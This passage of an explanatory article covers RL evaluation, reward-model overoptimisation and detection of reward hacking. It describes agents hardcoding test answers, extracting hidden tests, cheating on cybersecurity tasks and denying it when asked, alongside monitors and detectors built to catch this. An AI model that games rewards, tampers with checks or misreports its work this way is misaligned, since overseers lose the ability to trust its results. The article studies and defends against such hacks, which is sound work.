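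Fitted Q-evaluation came closest to working. For 16 earlier policies on the marker task, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the success rates measured on the robot. The correlation rose to 0.78 for the nine policies left after excluding the initial policy and six trained by plain imitation with human corrections. Within those six it was −0.37, so the method's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of policy. Nine policies is a small sample, and the policies ran on the robot in different rounds with different starting positions.

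The estimates were least useful for comparing candidates that performed similarly, which is where the researchers most needed them. In several comparisons of a policy with and without the critic's help, fitted Q-evaluation favoured the critic's help although the robot's results were nearly tied. For a set of new critics on the nut task, the estimates ranged only from 0.487 to 0.503, about the same as the variation between evaluators with different random seeds. One critic that ranked near the top by AUROC came last by fitted Q-evaluation. Ankile and colleagues then ran three of the candidates on the robot, and each succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts.

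Three identical scores don't prove that the critics were equally good. At a success rate of 72%, 50 attempts give a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take around 1,200 attempts per critic. Even with rollouts, some critics are too close to distinguish in a feasible number of attempts. Ankile and colleagues used the offline diagnostics to notice when a critic was getting worse, chose the amount of training based on critics that had worked before, and measured performance on the robot.

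| Signal | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman error | Almost none, since training computes a version of it | Overestimates that change little from step to step, and errors on unrecorded actions |
| Importance sampling | Behaviour probabilities and many episodes that resemble the new policy's | Outcomes of choices that the log rarely contains, and reasons for actions that the records omit |
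| Fitted Q-evaluation | A new training run for each policy | Errors where data are missing, and small differences between policies |
| Doubly robust estimation | Both of the above, and data kept apart from training | Errors in the fitted values that no recorded action corrects |
| Disagreement between critics | Training and storing extra critics | Any error that the critics share |
| Support measures | A model of the behaviour policy or a suitable measure of distance | Errors close to the data, and whether an unfamiliar action is good or bad |
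| Telling successes from failures | Labelled episodes kept out of training | Wrong rankings of the actions available in one state |

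## What changes when the reward itself is learned, as in language models?

A language model can restart from any half-finished answer, because it needs only the text so far to continue. By contrast, resetting a robot takes labour, and resetting a patient is impossible. This makes it easy to find out how a model's partial answer usually ends. It is harder to establish whether the finished answer is good, because in much language-model training the reward, like the critic, is learned.

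### Reward models and value models

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to learn a reward. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$, so that the score difference predicts the choice:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)]}}$$

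If one answer scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. With a three-point lead, the prediction is 95%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these predictions, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the model they started with.

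The critic in this setting is a *value model*, which takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the finished answer's score. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward comes only at the end. Adding a token only makes the text longer, so the action value of a token equals the state value of the text that includes it.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to any confident answer with a list of references, and one such answer deserves 0.3. Halfway through the answer, the value model predicts 0.9, and the finished answer scores 0.9. The value model has accurately predicted a wrong reward, so the critic error $P-A$ is zero and the specification error $A-W$ is 0.6. If it had predicted 0.9 for an answer that both scored and deserved 0.5, the whole 0.4 difference would have been critic error.

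A policy can exploit a reward model in much the same way as it exploits a critic, but it actually receives the reward model's inflated score, so rollouts cannot reveal the exploitation.

Many language models now train without a value model. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and credits each with its score minus the group's average. Without a critic, any errors the policy exploits are in the reward.

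Even where a value model exists, its errors matter more in some algorithms than in others. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, contrast two ways of crediting a piece of text $a$ that follows a partial answer $s$:

$$R - V(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(s\cdot a) - V(s)$$

Here $R$ is the final score, $V$ is the value model's prediction and $s\cdot a$ is the text with $a$ added. The formula on the left uses the value model only as a baseline. If $V(s)$ is 0.2 too high, every continuation of $s$ gets 0.2 too little credit, which adds noise but on average doesn't favour one continuation over another. In the formula on the right, an error in $V(s\cdot a)$ directly changes the credit for $a$, so the policy can learn to write passages that the value model overrates. Most current methods use the value model in a way that is close to the baseline formula. Wen and colleagues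 tried the riskier formula because it lets training stop each answer early, without waiting for a final score.

### Checking a value model by sampling continuations

This check repeats the earlier rollout procedure from the middle of an answer. The tester cuts stored answers at random points, has the frozen policy finish each one several times, and compares the average training reward with the value model's prediction at the cut.

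Wen and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters to write proofs for olympiad problems, with another language model as the judge. At each of four checkpoints, they took 256 partial proofs (248 at one) and sampled 16 continuations of each. At step 80, the value model's predictions for the partial proofs missed the average final score by 0.211 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of that is sampling noise. If half of all continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the average of 16 continuations has a standard error of 0.125, so even a perfect value model would appear to be off by about 0.1 on average.

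The training method relied on a different prediction. From each partial proof, the policy wrote 16 passages of up to 10,000 tokens, and the value model scored the text at the end of each passage. The average of these 16 values missed the average final score by only 0.065 at step 80. However, when a proof finished within 10,000 tokens, Wen and colleagues used its real score in place of a prediction. In 91 of the 256 groups every proof finished in time, so the two averages agreed by construction. Leaving out such groups gives these figures:

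| Training step | Average error, all groups | Average error, groups with at least one prediction | Average predicted minus actual, same groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.129 | 0.203 | +0.18 |
| 57 | 0.050 | 0.080 | +0.01 |
| 80 | 0.065 | 0.100 | −0.05 |
| 160 | 0.064 | 0.098 | −0.06 |

The value model overestimated considerably at step 40 and slightly underestimated later. The later predictions and the final scores come from the same 16 continuations, so luck in the first 10,000 tokens affects both averages and largely cancels out. The improvement from 0.211 to 0.100 therefore makes the later predictions look more accurate than they are.

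The test also covered only problems that training had marked as "ready". A problem qualified only if the policy had solved it at least once and the value model's recent error was below 0.18 on that problem and below 0.20 across problems. The figures therefore come from problems where the value model had already done well. The algorithm uses the value model on these problems, but the error over all problems was probably larger.

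The policy learns from the difference between continuations of the same partial proof. Wen and colleagues compared the credit the value model gave each continuation with the credit its final score would have given, and found a correlation of 0.388 at step 80. Final scores are noisy too, so even a perfect value model would not reach a correlation of 1. The resulting policy still did better than one trained with GRPO, with a peak score of 20.6% against 18.5%. When they let the value model assign credit on every problem, whether or not it was ready, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% in ten steps, while a comparable run that kept the readiness restriction reached 15.3%.

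None of this tests the judge, which graded proofs during training without a reference solution. If the judge had passed a certain kind of faulty proof every time, continuation sampling would have confirmed the value model's high predictions for such proofs.

### Good rankings and poor probabilities

When the final score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a value model's prediction should equal the probability of success. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking the Critic* that a critic can rank answers well long before its predictions match that probability. They trained a critic on mathematics problems with checkable answers and saved it every 100 steps. On answers from an early policy, the critic from step 200 already ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but its predictions for both were bunched together between 0 and 0.8.

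They then tested the saved critics on answers from ten versions of the policy. The best cut-off is the prediction that most accurately separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Critic from step | AUROC, all answers | AUROC within a problem | Predictions outside 0 to 1 | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.923 | 0.776 | 4% | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.930 | 0.789 | 56% | 1.08 |
| 800 | 0.960 | 0.837 | 8% | 0.54 |
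| 900 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 27% | 0.70 |

The critic's rankings improved slowly while the scale of its predictions fluctuated. At step 300, more than half of the predictions, which were meant to be probabilities, fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Such a critic can still help to choose between answers, but subtracting actual success rates from its predictions would mostly measure the error in scale.

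Much of the critic's ability to rank answers also came from recognising hard problems. After 256 tokens of an answer, the critic from step 800 had an AUROC of 0.958 across all problems, but 0.526, close to chance, among attempts at the same problem. The within-problem AUROC reached 0.84 only after 4,096 tokens.

Li and colleagues then froze a critic and used its prediction for each answer as the reward, which moves the critic's errors from $P-A$ into $A-W$. The critic they eventually chose underrated long answers. Among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, its prediction had a correlation of −0.43 with the answer's length. In a run with an earlier critic, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. The critic's average prediction went from 0.19 to 0.70 above the true success rate, and accuracy on separate test problems fell by 17 points.

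Correcting the prediction for length made the failure harder to see. One policy trained on the corrected prediction rose from 21.2% to 29.2% on a competition test, above the 25.0% peak from training on checked answers, but then fell to 16.2%. Throughout the run, the critic's average prediction on the training problems stayed within 0.075 of the success rate on those problems, so a plot of the value gap would not have revealed the decline. The answers did change, from stating their result about twice each to about 68 times by the end.

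Training became stable when Li and colleagues converted the corrected prediction into a reward of 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it. The policy then earns no extra reward by raising the prediction for an answer already above the cut-off. Answer lengths stayed within 13% of their starting values, and average accuracy on four tests was 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for training with checked answers.

### Proxy–gold curves

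Detecting specification error requires an estimate of $W$. The standard design is to plot, over the course of optimisation, the *proxy* score that training raises and a more trusted *gold* score that training never uses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against each proxy and measured the scores from both the proxy and the six-billion-parameter model.

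They measured optimisation by $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one. The gold score, set to 0 for the initial policy, followed one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors in the proxy eat into it. Each method has its own pair of coefficients. (The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.)

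Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$.

With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a divergence of 4. Best-of-$n$ has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The formula has the gold score falling back to 0 when $d = 4$, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

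The gold score peaked higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at a given divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

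Divergence is not a fair way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, partly because some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting either score.

A fall in the gold score as the proxy score rises is more informative than a gap between the two. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly, as it does with a critic that has noise but no traps. A falling gold score therefore requires a different kind of error, such as answers that the proxy badly overrates.

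The same rise and then fall in true reward also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those verdicts with half the error of a quadratic. But Wahi cites work on inference-time selection in which true reward under an imperfect proxy could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

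### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Suppose the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in gold score is at most

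$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy within divergence $K$ cannot concentrate on the best answers enough to gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and in this model the data contain no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of roughly $2pM$ draws from a normal distribution. The highest draw grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, as it did for a critic choosing among noisy estimates.

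With $p = 1$ and 1,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6 and the gain cannot exceed $3.9\sigma$. Using a million comparisons, a thousand times as many, raises the limit by 38%, to $5.4\sigma$. With 1,000 comparisons, a divergence above 7.6 can't raise the limit, but it still gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

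Real reward models apply what they learn from the answers people compared to other, similar answers, which the independence assumption rules out. Aouad and colleagues tested the form of the rule anyway. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the gold score. It describes how much gain is possible and levels off where the data run out, so it doesn't predict how steeply a particular policy's gold score will fall beyond that point.

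### Medical rubrics and legal answers

For open-ended questions, many developers now use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their weighted share of the total. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using GRPO and a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered 1,000 questions from a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The training judge graded these answers for the proxy score, and a stronger judge from another company, at 20 times the price, graded them for the gold score.

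The gold and proxy scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By then, the cheap judge was marking about 98% of the rubric as met on the training prompts.

A fall of three points from a peak may be partly luck, because the optimizer's curse also applies to the highest of 30 noisy measurements. If each measurement had an independent error of one point, the peak would be about two points too high on average. Li and colleagues subtract an allowance for this from their own peaks. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with science questions, the gold score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%, which is too large a fall for luck to explain.

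Their remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, with the same criteria removed for all answers to a prompt. A stock phrase that satisfies one generic criterion then no longer earns reward every time. With about half the criteria removed, the gold score over the last 200 steps averaged 30.1% on medicine, compared with 28.2% under the full rubric, and 57.4% on science, compared with 50.4%. The peak scores hardly changed, and the science score still fell by 16 points after its peak, so the method slowed the decline but did not stop it. These are single runs, although two smaller models mostly showed the same pattern.

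A hand-written proxy can also produce such a curve. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

The model had mostly stopped giving an answer. It ended 90% of its responses with the required answer line before training and 11% afterwards. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the formula kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so the model wrote until it was cut off, before reaching the final line. On the 35 or so questions that the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. That is too few answers to show that its legal reasoning was intact. Sahoo and Shenk note that testing the trained model with a higher limit would show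 whether it had learned to avoid answering or had only run out of tokens.

Their own gold curve barely showed the collapse. The gold score was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that doesn't answer both average close to zero. On the test questions, the average comes to about 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards. The collapse was obvious in accuracy, which counts a missing answer as a failure.

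### Is the gold score just another proxy?

Gao and colleagues defined the gold model's preferences as the truth in their experiment. Outside such an experiment, a gold score is another imperfect measurement, and when it disagrees with the proxy, the gold score could be wrong. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures.

Yang and colleagues reply that the argument depends on the direction of the curves, not the size of the gap. A gold judge that scores every response ten points too low shifts the whole gold curve down by ten points, but it cannot make the curve fall while the proxy rises. They concede that the reply fails if the judge's bias depends on how the policy writes. For example, if the gold judge gives bulleted lists lower scores and the policy uses more of them, the gold score falls even if the content is just as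 good.

So they looked for evidence in the answers. Late in training, the ordinary policy's responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science every response reached the length limit. These patterns are visible without relying on either judge. The judges also disagreed almost entirely in one direction. The weaker judge accepted many criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but it rejected at most 3.1% that the stronger judge accepted.

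The opposite mistake, missing real reward hacking, is more worrying because the scores don't reveal it. If both judges overrate the same padding, both scores rise. A judge from another company probably shares fewer errors with the training judge, but two language models can still agree because they share errors, just as two critics trained on the same data can.

Human audits avoid that dependence, but they need many judgements to detect small declines. With pass rates near 30%, reliably detecting a fall of three points takes roughly 3,700 independent judgements per checkpoint, while a fall of 22 points, as on the science questions, takes about 80. A small audit can therefore confirm a collapse but not a slow decline. Reviewers can also be misled. Sahoo and Shenk argue that lay readers take dense citations as a sign of expertise. In their audit, every case name they extracted from the trained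 model's answers looked plausible in form, but checking whether the cases existed would have required a legal database.

Where a task has checkable answers, they provide the strongest evidence of whether a policy is exploiting a learned reward. The legal questions had known answers, so the fall in accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In their mathematics runs, Li and colleagues used a program to compare each final answer with a reference. They also tested whether the declining policy was gaining credit by stating many results. Counting only the last result changed measured accuracy by at most 5.1 points, with no trend. But a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and tests of computer code cover only some of what the code should do.

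Whatever supplies the gold score, a checkpoint chosen for its high gold score needs a fresh evaluation, like any policy chosen by its estimate.

### Reward errors that help

It seems natural to judge a reward model by how far its scores are from the truth. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this can be misleading, because some errors speed up learning. They study a simple policy in which each possible answer $y$ has an adjustable number, its *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, training changes the logit at the rate

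$$\pi(y)\,\left[\,r(y) - \bar r\,\right],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An answer gains if its reward is above average, but it gains slowly if the policy rarely produces it.

Take a prompt with four possible answers. The last two columns are reward models with one error each.

| Answer | Initial probability | True reward | Underrates the mediocre answer | Overrates the nonsense |
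|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plausible nonsense | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the true reward, the policy's average is 0.16. The mediocre answer's logit initially grows at a rate of $0.30 \times 0.34 = 0.102$, about twelve times as fast as the best answer's, which grows at $0.01 \times 0.84 = 0.0084$. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer most of the time. Its average reward is then close to 0.5, the best answer is even rarer than at the start, and progress almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long.

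If the reward model scores the mediocre answer at 0, only the best answer is above average, so only its logit grows. The policy does worse at first because it no longer collects half-points for the mediocre answer, but it reaches the best answer much sooner.

That helpful error has an average size of $0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ over the initial policy's answers. The reward model that overrates the nonsense has an average error of only 0.05, but it gives the nonsense and the best answer the same score. Because the nonsense starts out five times as likely, the best answer never becomes as likely as the nonsense during training. The policy ends with at least five sixths of its probability on nonsense and a true reward of at most 0.17.

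Other errors hardly matter. If the reward model scores a bad answer at −1 instead of −0.5 when the average is 0, the policy avoids it either way. Errors on answers that the initial policy almost never gives also have little effect, though this guarantee weakens rapidly as training continues.

The proofs cover a single prompt, a simple policy and exact updates, so they don't show what happens in a large language model. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real ones. The usual measure of a reward model is the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Versions of this measure that weighted mistakes by their expected harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. They also found that giving partial credit for partly correct answers can hold back a policy that is much more likely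 to produce those than fully correct ones. The harm from a reward error therefore depends on the policy being trained, so the same reward model can be adequate for one language model and poor for another.

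## If the return is real, how can one tell whether the task was done?

Comparing predicted and actual return can miss a failure to do the task, because both are measured by the specified reward. If that reward favours the wrong behaviour, a critic can still predict the return perfectly, and the value gap is then zero.

### A hack with no value gap

Suppose an agent has to write a program that returns the median of a list of numbers. Its reward is the share of five visible tests that the program passes, given on submission and not discounted. The agent reads the tests and writes a program that stores the five test lists with their answers and returns 0 for any other list.

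This program earns the full reward of 1. The training data contain many similar programs, so the critic predicts 1 as soon as the stored answers appear in the code. Rollouts from that point earn 1, so the value gap is zero. The Bellman error is also zero, since each prediction equals the next and the last equals the reward. Several critics would agree, and the program is well covered by the training data, so neither disagreement nor support measures would reveal a problem.

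The table compares this program with two honest ones. The last column is the share of 100 new lists, half of even length, for which each program gives the right answer.

| Program | Predicted | Visible tests | New lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the five answers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Sorts the list but takes the lower middle number | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Computes the median correctly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

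The critic is right in every row. Its predictions and the visible tests don't distinguish the stored answers from the correct program, and both rank the stored answers above a flawed program that works about half the time. Training on this reward would therefore move the agent away from the flawed program, possibly towards the useless stored answers.

### Checks that don't rely on the reward

Only the new lists exposed the stored answers, because training never used them. Other checks also bring in information that the reward leaves out.

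| Check | Expected from competence | Expected from a hack | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test cases | A score close to the visible one | A much lower score | Hidden cases that share the visible cases' mistakes |
| An outcome kept out of training | It improves as the reward rises | It stays flat or gets worse | Other influences on the outcome |
| Closing the suspected loophole and running again | Little change | A collapse, or a switch to another loophole | A change that makes the task harder for everyone |
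| Reviewing the agent's actions | Steps that lead to the result | Steps that copy an answer or alter the check | Missed cases, and odd but legitimate steps |
| Comparing with a trusted policy | Differences that someone can explain | Unexplained differences where the reward rises | Real improvements that look strange |

A small drop on hidden tests is normal. A program that handles 90% of lists correctly has a 59% chance of passing all five visible tests, and it will then score about 90% on new ones. This kind of luck does not explain a fall from 100% to 1%. Hidden tests do not help when their author has misunderstood the task. If the author believes the lower middle number is the median, the flawed program passes every test.

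The agent also must not be able to access the hidden tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about a task's hidden tests. Developers can also spoil hidden tests by picking the checkpoint that scores highest on them.

Outcomes kept out of training work like the gold scores for language models, but they can be facts about the world instead of a judge's opinion. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, mention YouTube, where optimising for watch time harmed viewers' satisfaction, though anyone measuring only watch time would have seen a success.

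Closing a suspected loophole gives the most direct evidence of whether the policy relied on it. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer, disguised as a problem number. With the leak in place, the trained model answered 67.9% of test problems correctly. Its score fell to 5.7% when they counted only the problems it got right both with the leaked answer and with a wrong answer in its place. The same model trained without any leak reached 48.4%, so the problems were not simply too hard for it. On programming tasks, the three figures were 81.9%, 16.2% and 36.5%.

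This test can also wrongly flag honest work. A wrong hint might confuse a model that would have solved the problem without a hint. And if a model honestly solves a problem half the time and gets one attempt under each hint, half of its correct answers will seem, by chance, to depend on the leak. Repeating each attempt and adding a version with no hint would distinguish these cases from real dependence on the leak.

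Telling an agent not to use a loophole is less effective than closing it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Only 26.1% of attempts succeeded without cheating. That figure probably understates what the models can do, since a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. The strictest prompt included a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

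Audits like this one depend on reading what the agent did. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model as a monitor to read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions. An attempt counts as cheating if the agent goes outside the task's scope or breaks the rules. In July 2026 AISI found cheating by all five models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. The highest rate was 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) for GPT-5.4 and the lowest was 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. At NIST, the US standards institute, people confirm each reported case of successful cheating, which reduces false alarms but doesn't catch cases the software missed.

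Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when AISI asked them. The agent's written reasoning is also incomplete evidence. Højmark and colleagues ran two training checkpoints related to OpenAI's o3 model through tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output. The reasoning discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, while the final action was aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

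### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues proposed another kind of alarm in 2022, after studying how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the arcade game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy, and the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

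More capable policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly at a certain model size. On the highway, where the proxy was average speed, small policies let cars merge from the ramp and slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the policies stopped their cars on the ramp, the same hack that appeared in the later traffic experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. Average speed really did rise, so an accurate critic would have predicted the rise and the value gap would have stayed near zero. Extrapolating from the smaller policies would also have missed the change.

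In the other tasks, whether a policy counts as failing depends heavily on the choice of true reward. In the pandemic simulation, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. In the insulin task, larger policies reduced the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Whether a patient would object might depend on whether insurance covers the insulin in full.

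Greater capability did not always do harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and picked up more points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents instead found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level.)

A policy can hack a proxy even when the proxy tracks the true reward closely. In most of the cases where hacking occurred, the two rewards were clearly positively correlated over the states that the trained policy visited. The correlation was lower than early in training, but still high. A positive correlation means that the rewards tend to rise and fall together from one episode to another, which can remain true while training lowers the average true reward.

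Because the true reward is often unavailable, Pan and colleagues suggested *anomaly detection*. The tester starts with a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable, though not excellent. The tester then runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities the two policies give each action in the current situation. A large difference means the trusted policy would probably have done something else.

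They tried three versions of this on 74 policies, 38 of them problematic according to their true reward. No version worked on every task. On the pandemic task, one measure of the average difference had an AUROC of 45.2%, slightly worse than guessing, while a measure of how much the difference varied over time reached 88.1%. A tester would not have known in advance which measure to use. That task had only six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, so the detectors correctly ordered 19 and 37 of the 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy.

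A policy's distance from trusted behaviour also measures its novelty. Dharna and colleagues recount how AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, discovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over a very long time. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which human players now study. A detector that measured distance from human play would have flagged the program most strongly just as it surpassed human play.

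### Detecting hacks from gradients and records

Recent detectors look at single answers or attempts, and people have to label some of these before anyone can measure a detector's accuracy. Wang and colleagues used their leaked-answer test for this purpose. Their detector, GRIFT, does not rely on the wording of an answer alone. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt and answer, calculate the gradient that would make the model more likely to produce that answer. To save time, calculate it only for small added components in five layers of the network.
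2. Compress the gradient to about a thousand numbers, which form the answer's *fingerprint*.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. Have a strong language model read the 16 most typical answers from each cluster and decide which cluster contains more hacks.
5. Score every other answer by its distance from the two cluster centres.

Copying a leaked answer should change the network in a different direction from solving the problem, even if the written reasoning looks equally plausible. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on 1,498 mathematics problems, 2,297 programming tasks and 730 multiple-choice logic questions. On the logic questions, where a model can score by guessing, GPT-5 supplied the labels by judging whether the reasoning was sound.

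GRIFT had an F1 score of around 80% on logic and programming. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that are hacks and the share of hacks that the detector flags. An earlier method, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model already has its answer, scored about 60% on both. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming.

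Wang and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, and it can't be calculated from F1 alone. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hacks, and 80% of the answers it flags are hacks. If half of 1,000 answers are hacks, it catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 honest answers, or 20%. If only 100 are hacks, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 20 of the 900 honest answers, or about 2%. F1 can also overstate how good a detector is when hacks are common. On the logic questions, hacks made up 78% of answers late in training, and at that rate a detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 88%.

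The clusters were also less pure than the language model's judgments suggested. In the programming experiment, the model judged 94–100% of the typical answers from the better cluster to be honest, but the leaked-answer test confirmed only 55–59% of that whole cluster, compared with about 9% of the other. The method got worse when hacks exceeded 90% of answers, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. Even so, the fingerprints were useful for choosing training data. Further training on answers GRIFT had selected gave a true accuracy of 37.1% on mathematics, compared with 32.0% for randomly selected answers.

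*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) does report false alarms. Its detector was trained on records from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at command-line tasks that includes their commands, the results and their written reasoning. The collection's creators had told some agents to cheat, then edited the records to hide the instruction. Belenky and colleagues discarded 1,246 records that still showed traces of it, leaving 7,114 labelled records. About a third were successful hacks, another third came from agents that were told to cheat but solved the task properly or failed, and the rest came from agents that were never told to cheat.

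Their network has 14 million parameters, small enough to train on a laptop in 15 hours. It turns each record into a point, placing records with similar labels close together, and a simple classifier then separates hacks from the rest. On 690 records from tasks left out of training, the AUROC was 0.947. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the 467 other records, the classifier detected 83% of the 223 hacks.

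GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, had an AUROC of 0.951 on 442 of these records and caught 71% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate. On the same records, the small detector had an AUROC of 0.965 and caught 91%. This subset was easier because it excluded agents that had received the instruction but didn't hack. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much per record as GPT-5.4.

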